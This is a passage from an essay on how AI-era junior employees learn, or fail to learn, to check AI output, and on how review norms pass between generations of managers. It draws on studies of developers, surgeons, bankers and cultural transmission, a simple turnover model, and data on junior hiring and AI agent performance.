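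It also offers little evidence that juniors think checking is somebody else's job. Juniors and seniors both felt responsible for code they submitted, and one junior was uneasy about putting their name to code they could not explain. But another junior said that seniors have to trust juniors to have tested their work, while a senior worried that colleagues worn out by the volume of AI-written code would trust juniors too readily. If each group relies on the other, the code may not be checked properly, even though both believe in checking.

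Employers often decided whether developers used AI agents, either by banning them or by requiring them. Feng and colleagues conclude that these policies limit developers more than their own inclinations do, which is what supporters of the circumstance view would expect.

### Cautious beginners

The most direct evidence against a simple generational divide in checking AI comes from *Verification-Conditioned Use* (Bastos and Ribeiro, 2026), a Brazilian study based on interviews with 13 interns and junior developers who had been in their jobs for four months to about two years. Whether they used AI depended mainly on whether they could check the result. They gave it routine tasks such as page layouts and simple database operations, and kept for themselves work that depended on business rules or the design of the whole system.

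These juniors described relying on AI most where they already understood the work, although people often assume that beginners rely on it most where they know least. One would use it only for things she already knew how to do, because otherwise she could not judge the answer. Another let AI write a financial rule that he did not understand. The client found a mistake in it, and his team had to undo the affected transactions.

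The juniors protected themselves by reading everything the AI wrote before accepting it, asking it to explain its choices and continuing to practise coding by hand. Bastos and Ribeiro found that this self-discipline did not depend on how long they had been in the job. For example, a junior with a year's experience and an intern with four months both refused to use code they did not understand.

That comparison covers a very narrow range of experience, and the study included no senior developers. The study shows that some people who start with AI are careful, but not that they are as careful as people who started before it, or that they trust AI less. The juniors may also have described themselves too favourably, since nearly all of them denied having become dependent on AI, although nearly all agreed that it makes people dependent.

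The juniors may have learned some of this caution at work. One had an older team leader who disliked AI and taught him without it. Another had formal training in AI tools and said that studying them had made her trust them less. These opposite policies seem to have produced similar caution, perhaps because in both cases someone had taken care over how the junior learned. Most of the others worked for companies that allowed AI but provided no training in it.

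### How surgical robots and financial software changed junior work

Generative AI is too new for researchers to have followed beginners into senior posts. Two studies of earlier technology show how a tool can change what juniors are able to practise and question.

Matt Beane's *Shadow Learning* (2018) is based on two years of observing surgery at five sites and on interviews at 13 leading American teaching hospitals. In traditional open surgery, a trainee and a senior surgeon work on the patient together. The trainee does the easier parts first and takes on harder ones over time. A surgical robot lets one person at a console control all the instruments, so the senior surgeon no longer needs the trainee's help. The senior surgeon also knows the trainee would be slower and make more mistakes.

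In *Learning to Work With Intelligent Machines*, Beane (2020) gives the example of a trainee who would be lucky to operate for more than 15 minutes of a four-hour procedure. Beane told UC Santa Barbara that trainees get "ten to twenty times less practice". They also had less information when they wanted to question what was happening, because a surgeon at the console cannot see the patient's whole body. Some trainees asked the technicians at the bedside instead.

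Only a minority became competent with the robot. They specialised early at the expense of their general training, rehearsed in ways their hospitals did not favour, and operated near the limit of their ability with little supervision. Some got this practice in departments where the senior surgeons knew the robot less well and so let them do more. Beane does not recommend copying them, but their success suggests that the others lacked practice.

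Surgical robots mostly took away the chance to practise. In an investment bank, how teams divided the work also affected whether anyone asked questions. For *When Knowledge Work and Analytical Technologies Collide*, Anthony (2021) spent two years studying four groups of bankers who used software to analyse companies. In some groups, juniors ran the software and only seniors interpreted the results. In others, juniors interpreted the results too, and seniors commented on their reasoning.

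Juniors and seniors who divided the work came to trust the software without understanding its calculations, while those who interpreted the results together knew what the software was doing and how it could affect the answer. According to Beane, bankers who worked together discovered that programs they had treated as interchangeable sometimes produced valuations of the same company that differed by billions of dollars. However, working together was slower and introduced some mistakes that were hard to catch.

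This is the best evidence that people can learn early on that checking is not their job. The juniors in the divided groups stopped asking questions without being told to, because the division of work made someone else responsible for questioning the results. The seniors in those groups had that responsibility and still did not question the software. One likely reason is that they did not have to respond to a junior's reasoning, which would have made them think about where the numbers came from.

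Anthony found that the divided arrangement also held back juniors' expertise and affected their careers. The evidence comes from only four groups in one bank, and people with different attitudes may have joined different groups. But all four used the same kind of software, so the technology alone did not determine who questioned it.

### Whether people can learn to check without first doing the work

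If AI now does the work through which juniors used to learn, employers could try to teach checking directly. In *Who learns to think like a lawyer*, Cline (2026) doubts that this is possible for junior lawyers who review AI drafts from the start. An experienced lawyer notices that a memo omits an important case because they once made that mistake and somebody corrected them, which has never happened to a junior who has only reviewed drafts.

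In *Ascertaining Learning*, Osano (2026) proposes that mathematics students should do a kind of work themselves before handing it to AI, and hand over only as much as they can check. The same rule would suit trainees. Osano distinguishes generative AI from calculators, in reply to the usual objection that people had the same fears about calculators and mathematical ability did not collapse. Students with calculators still had to set up the problem and decide whether the answer made sense, whereas generative AI can attempt every step and can give wrong answers that sound right.

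Osano leaves open whether people must do the work before they can learn to check it, or whether teachers have just always taught in that order. If doing the work is essential, employers training AI-native managers will have to set aside some work for juniors to do by hand, even when AI could do it faster. If it isn't, they could train reviewers in less time and leave that work to AI.

One method is to have trainees look for planted errors. *How AI Changes the Apprenticeship Path*, by the patent law firm Schwegman Lundberg & Woessner, describes a tool that gives trainees source documents and AI-written work with deliberate flaws, which they have to find. Trainees would practise recognising errors and might also learn to expect them. But the firm presents the tool as a reason to work there, so its account is not good evidence that the training works.

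A convincing test would randomly assign trainees to either find planted errors or draft by hand, then compare how many errors each group catches in unfamiliar work several months later. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) warns that equal hours of training do not guarantee equal learning, so researchers would have to measure what each group had learned. It adds that no one has yet measured how the ability to detect errors develops over the long run.

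### From junior employee to manager

Nearly all the AI-era beginners in these studies are still students or junior employees. They may be ten years from managing anyone, which gives them time to learn what they missed. A gap in knowledge after an hour with a new programming tool could close within weeks of ordinary work. It is less likely to close if the work never requires them to judge a result, as in the bank's divided groups.

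How a company chooses its managers also affects how many of them can check AI's work. Suppose it has 100 recruits who all produce equally good work with AI, but only 50 of them could recognise a serious error in that work. If the company promotes 20 recruits based on this work, about 10 of them will have the skill. Now suppose it first gives all the recruits a test without AI, which 90% of the skilled recruits and 20% of the others pass. If it then promotes 20 at random from the 45 skilled recruits and 10 others who passed, about 16 will have the skill.

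The elite programming contests appear to work like this test. Most employers have nothing similar, and a test taken at home might not help. In an early trial of their experiment, Shen and Tamkin found that 35% of the people they had told not to use AI used it anyway, and about 25% still did after a stricter warning.

A company that promotes people for AI-assisted work alone may therefore appoint managers who have never had to find a serious error themselves. Even a careful one might read every contract and still miss the notice period, as Priya did.

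## How a review norm passes from one cohort of managers to the next

New managers join colleagues who share an expectation about how much AI output a person should examine. That expectation can outlast everyone who now holds it if enough of their replacements bring it with them or learn it after they arrive. That depends on whom the company hires, what it teaches them and who leaves.

### Hiring, socialisation and turnover

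J. Richard Harrison and Glenn Carroll, who study organisations using ideas from demography, published a model of this process in 1991. In the model, hiring determines how well newcomers fit the culture when they arrive, socialisation then moves them closer to it, and turnover removes people, some of whom fit better than others. They simulated the model and found results they would have missed by looking at socialisation alone. Their 2006 book, *Culture and Demography in Organizations*, applies the model to mergers, top management teams and terrorist organisations.

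In an article for Stanford's business school, LaPlante (2006) explains how these processes work in a merger. Companies can hire selectively by using personality tests or having several people interview each candidate. Colleagues can socialise employees through pressure, and management can do so through training and bonuses. The model also includes "alienation", the extent to which people who don't fit in choose to leave. Selective hiring, socialisation by management and alienation had the strongest effects on whether two merged cultures became one. This implies that companies should let misfits know they don't fit, but Carroll warns that this advice depends on the assumptions of a theoretical model.

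All of these processes could also spread a norm of not checking. If a company rewards managers for approving AI drafts quickly, newcomers will learn to do the same, and a manager who misses targets because they read carefully may fit in poorly and leave.

Newcomers also influence one another. In a related model from Carroll and Harrison's *The dynamics of cultural influence networks*, everyone in an organisation can influence everyone else, and the strength of each tie changes with how similar the two people are. AI-native managers who have more in common with one another than with their seniors might therefore listen mainly to one another.

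Research on families suggests that the influence of the times can be strong. *How can you capture cultural dynamics?* (Kashima, 2014) describes a study that compared young people's values with those of their parents and with the combined values of three unrelated people, two from the parents' generation and one from their own. The young people's values were linked as strongly to those of the unrelated people as to their mothers', and more strongly than to their fathers'. A recruit's ideas about AI may likewise come as much from the times as from a particular boss.

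### How fast a norm fades as managers are replaced

A much simpler model than Harrison and Carroll's can show how much socialisation matters. Suppose a company has 100 managers, 90 of whom hold the norm that a person should check AI output. The company replaces 10% of its managers each year, and those who leave are as likely to hold the norm as those who stay. Only 20% of newcomers already hold the norm when they join.

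Let *s(t)* be the share of managers who hold the norm in year *t*, *r* the share replaced each year, and *p* the share of newcomers who bring the norm. A newcomer without it learns it with probability *k × s(t)*, so learning is more likely where more colleagues hold it. The share in the following year is then

*s(t+1) = (1 − r) × s(t) + r × [p + (1 − p) × k × s(t)]*

If newcomers learn nothing (*k* = 0), 81 of the 90 holders remain after the first year and two newcomers bring the norm, for a total of 83. If *k* is 0.8, each of the other eight newcomers has a 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% chance of learning it. About six of them do, so the total falls only to about 89. The table shows these cases over a longer period and adds two others.

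| What happens to newcomers | After 10 years | After 20 years | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% bring the norm, nobody learns it | 44% | 29% | 20% |
| 20% bring it, others learn it (*k* = 0.8) | 79% | 72% | 56% |
| 20% bring it, others learn it less readily (*k* = 0.4) | 59% | 44% | 29% |
| 50% bring it, others learn it (*k* = 0.8) | 87% | 85% | 83% |

The long-run share is *p / [1 − k × (1 − p)]*. The rate of replacement, *r*, does not appear in this formula, so faster turnover only brings the company to the same share sooner. If no newcomers brought the norm and *k* were 0.8, the norm would eventually disappear, but 74% of managers would still hold it after ten years, so the company could look secure during that time.

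The figures are invented, and the model makes the norm more likely to survive by assuming that newcomers can see whether their colleagues check. A manager who reviews AI drafts alone at home may hold the norm firmly without passing it on to anyone. The model also assumes that managers who hold the norm never lose it, but cardiologists who moved to a new region adopted most of the local practice within a year.

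### Laboratory groups that replaced their members one by one

Psychologists have watched norms pass through several "generations" in an afternoon by replacing the members of a small group in turn. Robert Jacobs and Donald Campbell did this in 1961 with an optical illusion in which a still point of light in a dark room seems to move. In one version that Kashima describes, two members of a group of three worked for the experimenters and claimed to see very large movements, and the third began to report large movements too. The experimenters then replaced the two collaborators, one at a time, with people who didn't know about the arrangement, and kept replacing the longest-serving members.

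*Cultural evolution in laboratory microsocieties including traditions of rule giving* (Baum, Richerson and colleagues) reports that the exaggerated estimates in Jacobs and Campbell's experiment survived for several generations after the last collaborator had left, but gradually shrank to normal. Jacobs and Campbell concluded that social influence alone could not sustain an arbitrary belief against "continuous spontaneous innovation in a natural direction", as quoted in *Persistence of Contrasting Traditions in Cultural Evolution* (Caldwell and Eve, 2014).

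A review norm could fade in a similar way. Suppose a new manager is told to read every AI draft, finds that nearly all of them are fine and starts to skip a few. The next manager learns this habit and skips a few more. Unlike an exaggerated estimate, checking is useful, which should slow the decline. But the benefit is hard to notice, because a manager who prevents a mistake doesn't see the harm it would have done.

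In 1977 the sociologist Lynne Zucker repeated the experiment with different instructions. In one condition, as Kashima describes it, participants were told to think of the group as something like an office, where people have different jobs and the organisation stays the same when one person retires and another arrives. Newcomers adopted the exaggerated estimates more reliably than in the original version, although the norm was just as arbitrary.

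Zucker (1987), in *Institutional Theories of Organization*, argues more generally that newcomers easily pick up such practices, which can then last a long time without anyone justifying them. Routines become harder to change when the organisation writes them down, when they have a long history and when other routines depend on them. A company could apply this by including the review of AI output in managers' job descriptions and sending invoices only after the review is done. But later managers might keep signing off on the output without reading it.

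Zucker also argues that punishing people for ignoring a practice tends to weaken it, because punishment implies that the alternative is attractive. This is a problem for the circumstance view, which predicts that penalties will sustain checking. Experiments show that incentives can change how people use AI within minutes, but they provide little evidence about what people would pass on once the incentives were gone. A fine might make today's managers check but also lead their successors to see checking as a burden.

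Companies may need more formal training as recruits become less like their seniors. Zucker describes a study of law firms by Pamela Tolbert, who found that firms relied less on formal reviews and training programmes when more of their new lawyers came from the same law school as the older ones. Shared schooling seems to have partly replaced these formal methods. Pre-AI managers and AI-native recruits have less working experience in common, so an employer that has always expected recruits to learn careful review by example may have to start teaching it.

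### When people copy a norm without knowing whether it works

Caldwell and Eve studied when an early solution survives. They recruited 100 people to build towers out of spaghetti and modelling clay, in chains of five. Each person saw photographs of the previous two towers in their chain, the first of which the experimenters had built to one of two designs. Taller towers earned more money. In half the chains, the experimenters falsely claimed that each tower would first go through structural tests, which made the final payment seem harder to predict.

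People who expected the tests copied more. By the main measure of similarity, their towers overlapped by 53% with those they had seen, compared with 39% in the other chains. The third, fourth and fifth builders never saw the experimenters' towers, but those who expected tests still built towers that resembled them more than chance would explain. In the other chains, the resemblance had disappeared by then. One of the two original designs led to taller towers, but people copied both about equally well.

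Managers who review AI output face similar uncertainty, since they rarely find out whether an unread draft would have caused harm. If they respond as the builders did, they will mostly copy their predecessors, which would help preserve the existing review norm whether it is careful or careless.

Checking could also be hard to pass on because it takes time now and any benefit comes later. Baum and colleagues tested a norm of this kind. Groups of four students repeatedly chose whether to solve an anagram on a red card or a blue one. A red card paid each student 10 cents, while a blue card paid 25 cents but made the group wait before the next choice. Anagrams took about a minute, so with a three-minute wait, blue earned roughly 6 cents a minute and red earned 10. Every 12 minutes, a newcomer replaced the longest-serving member.

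With the three-minute wait, all six groups strongly preferred red by the fourth generation and kept choosing it as their members changed. With a two-minute wait, red still earned more than blue, which earned about 8 cents a minute, but the groups varied more and two later swung towards blue. A norm of giving up an immediate reward can therefore survive the replacement of everyone who started it, but it is less reliable when the benefit is small. The students usually had to discuss the choice and explain it to newcomers because the pattern was hard to detect.

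These experiments lasted hours, and a student who ignored the group's norm risked at most a few dollars. They show that such a norm can fade or last, but not how many years it would survive in a company. They also suggest that managers who want a norm of checking to last should explain to newcomers which mistakes it has prevented.

### How long one manager's influence lasts

Evidence from a real company covers much longer periods. Minni (2025), in *Making the Invisible Hand Visible*, followed more than 200,000 white-collar workers and 30,000 managers at a consumer-goods multinational from 2011 to 2021. The company regularly moves managers between teams, and workers have no control over who arrives.

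Minni classed about a quarter of the managers as "high-flyers" because they had first become managers unusually young. She compared teams that went from an ordinary manager to a high-flyer with teams that went from one ordinary manager to another. Both groups changed managers, so the comparison removes the effect of the change itself. Seven years later, workers who had gained a high-flyer earned 13% more and had made 40% more sideways moves to other jobs in the company. In 15 countries with data on sales staff, those who had gained a high-flyer had also increased their sales.

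The benefit lasted after workers moved to another boss. Those who went from a high-flyer to an ordinary manager did no worse than those who went from one high-flyer to another. The gains were larger for younger workers, which fits the idea that people are easier to influence early on.

Minni's explanation for this is that high-flyers noticed what people were good at and helped them move into jobs that suited them, not that they left habits behind. Job changes account for 64% of the rise in pay, and Minni found little support for attributing the gains to teaching or closer monitoring. A worker who moves from customer service to logistics can keep benefiting without remembering anything the manager believed. Later managers can't easily undo a good match, though they might undo a habit of checking by rewarding speed.

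*Managers and the Cultural Transmission of Gender Norms* (Minni, Nguyen and two colleagues, 2026) uses the same sort of rotation to study something closer to a norm. It examines what happens when managers work abroad and bring with them the attitudes to women that are common in their home country. The company requires such postings for promotion to senior leadership and, according to the Becker Friedman Institute's summary of the study, chooses the location for reasons unrelated to those attitudes. The researchers used survey answers from people of the same country and generation as the managers, rather than asking the managers for their views.

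Managers from countries with attitudes one standard deviation more progressive reduced the pay gap between men and women by 5 percentage points, or 18%, mainly because women were promoted more often. The gap stayed smaller after these managers left. This alone does not show that they passed on a norm, because promoted women usually keep their higher salaries whatever the next manager thinks.

Pay gaps also narrowed in the teams of local managers who dealt with the foreign manager but didn't report to them. Of all the evidence on managers, this comes closest to showing a norm passing from one to another. The effects were strongest in the more conservative countries, so a newcomer can spread a norm that isn't already common.

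A careful manager who joins a careless office might have a similar influence on how colleagues review AI output. But colleagues can see who gets promoted, and they usually can't see how closely someone reads a draft. A manager who approves everything unread could also have the opposite influence, by showing the rest of the office how much time that saves.

### What happens if companies hire fewer juniors

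Senior staff can pass a norm on to junior staff only if the firm still employs junior staff. The evidence that AI is reducing their number is mixed. In their review, Rost and Stephany cite a 2026 study by Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues, which found that employment among workers aged 22 to 25 had fallen substantially in the occupations most exposed to AI, relative to less exposed ones. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. Other researchers have found declines in employment or hiring among young workers in exposed occupations, including in Sweden.

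Several 2026 studies that Rost and Stephany discuss question whether AI is the cause, or whether juniors are affected more than others.

- Lambert and Schindler found that jobs exposed to AI are often also jobs that people can do from home. The link between AI and the fall in junior hiring weakens once both are taken into account.
- Arntz and colleagues found no statistically significant link in Germany between exposure to AI and employment among people aged 20 to 29, after allowing for home working and the recession. They consider the recession the main cause of the decline.
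- Fairlie and Wu found no significant relative rise in unemployment among recent American college graduates.
- Ando and colleagues found that job advertisements in 110 economies had fallen in occupations more exposed to AI since ChatGPT appeared, but not significantly more for junior posts than for senior ones.

Some of these results are compatible. For example, graduates can avoid unemployment by taking work in less exposed occupations, even while firms hire fewer of them into exposed ones. But the results make it risky to assume that AI has already stopped review norms from passing from one generation of managers to the next.

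Managers' intentions are clearer than the employment figures. The German managers in Rost and Stephany's survey expected AI to reduce junior hiring more than experienced hiring. They were also more willing to use AI instead of a new junior for standardised tasks than for complex ones, by 0.54 points on a five-point scale. Many juniors have traditionally entered a profession through standardised tasks, so a company may cut the work that teaches people the skills its remaining work requires.

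Even a company whose managers still believe in review could fail to pass the norm on, because a careful manager who supervises AI systems instead of juniors has nobody to teach. In the replacement model, *k* falls even though the share of managers who hold the norm has not yet changed.

The number of recruits also limits whom a company can promote. Suppose it needs ten new managers a year and promotes people who have worked there for ten years. One recruit in five stays that long, and half of those who stay have learned to check AI output well. If the company hired 100 juniors a year, it has 20 candidates and ten good reviewers, enough to fill every post. If it hired only 40, it has eight candidates and four good reviewers. It must find the other six reviewers outside, where competitors may have made the same cuts.

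The company would not notice this for ten years. By then it might need fewer managers, or it might give its few juniors much more individual teaching. Some employers seem to be changing junior work instead of only cutting it. Rost and Stephany cite a study by Westby and colleagues, which found that advertisements for junior software jobs fell relative to senior ones after ChatGPT's release, while employers wanted more experience and problem-solving for the remaining junior posts. Recruits to these posts might practise judging work earlier, but their employers would be relying on someone else to have given these recruits experience.

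### When AI-native managers will take over

Someone who started work at 24 in 2024 will be 34 in 2034 and 54 in 2054. Many people reach a first management post in their early thirties, and large companies often appoint chief executives in their fifties. On that timetable, the first large group of AI-native managers will arrive in the early 2030s, but their generation will not run most large companies until around the middle of the century.

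A new generation will start supervising earlier than official job titles indicate. At the multinational Minni studied, 21% of white-collar staff supervised at least one person, but only 14% held a management grade, so at least a third of supervisors were not yet officially managers. An employee who started in 2024 could be approving a trainee's AI-assisted work by 2027.

Founders become managers sooner still, because nobody has to promote them. A person who started work in 2024 could found a company in 2026 and decide at once how much of its AI output anyone reads. The company may have no older managers to set an example. If founders copy routines from their former employers, as the Silicon Valley lawyers seem to have done, an AI-native founder will have had only a couple of years to learn them. Start-ups may therefore show what AI-native management looks like long before established companies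 do, although people who found companies so young are an unusual group.

AI is changing much faster than one generation of managers replaces another. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects and counts how often the result is at least as good as a professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in *Remote Labor Index* in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. That rise took 13 months, compared with the ten years between a first job and a first management post. Over the next few years, any change in how much managers check will therefore come mostly from people who are already managers.

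The skill that reviewers need is changing just as quickly. On projects like those in the index, a manager who rejected everything unread in October 2025 would have been right 97.5% of the time. With the best system of November 2026, rejecting everything would have been right only 58.7% of the time, and accepting everything would have been right less than half the time. Telling good work from bad therefore matters more than it did a year earlier. If success rates reach 95%, accepting everything will usually be right, and it will be much harder to persuade a new manager that looking for the other 5% is worth the time.

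Someone who started work in 2024 learned on AI systems that failed at nearly all such projects, while someone who starts in 2027 may rarely see an obvious failure. By 2034 the first could be teaching the second to look for mistakes that AI stopped making years earlier.
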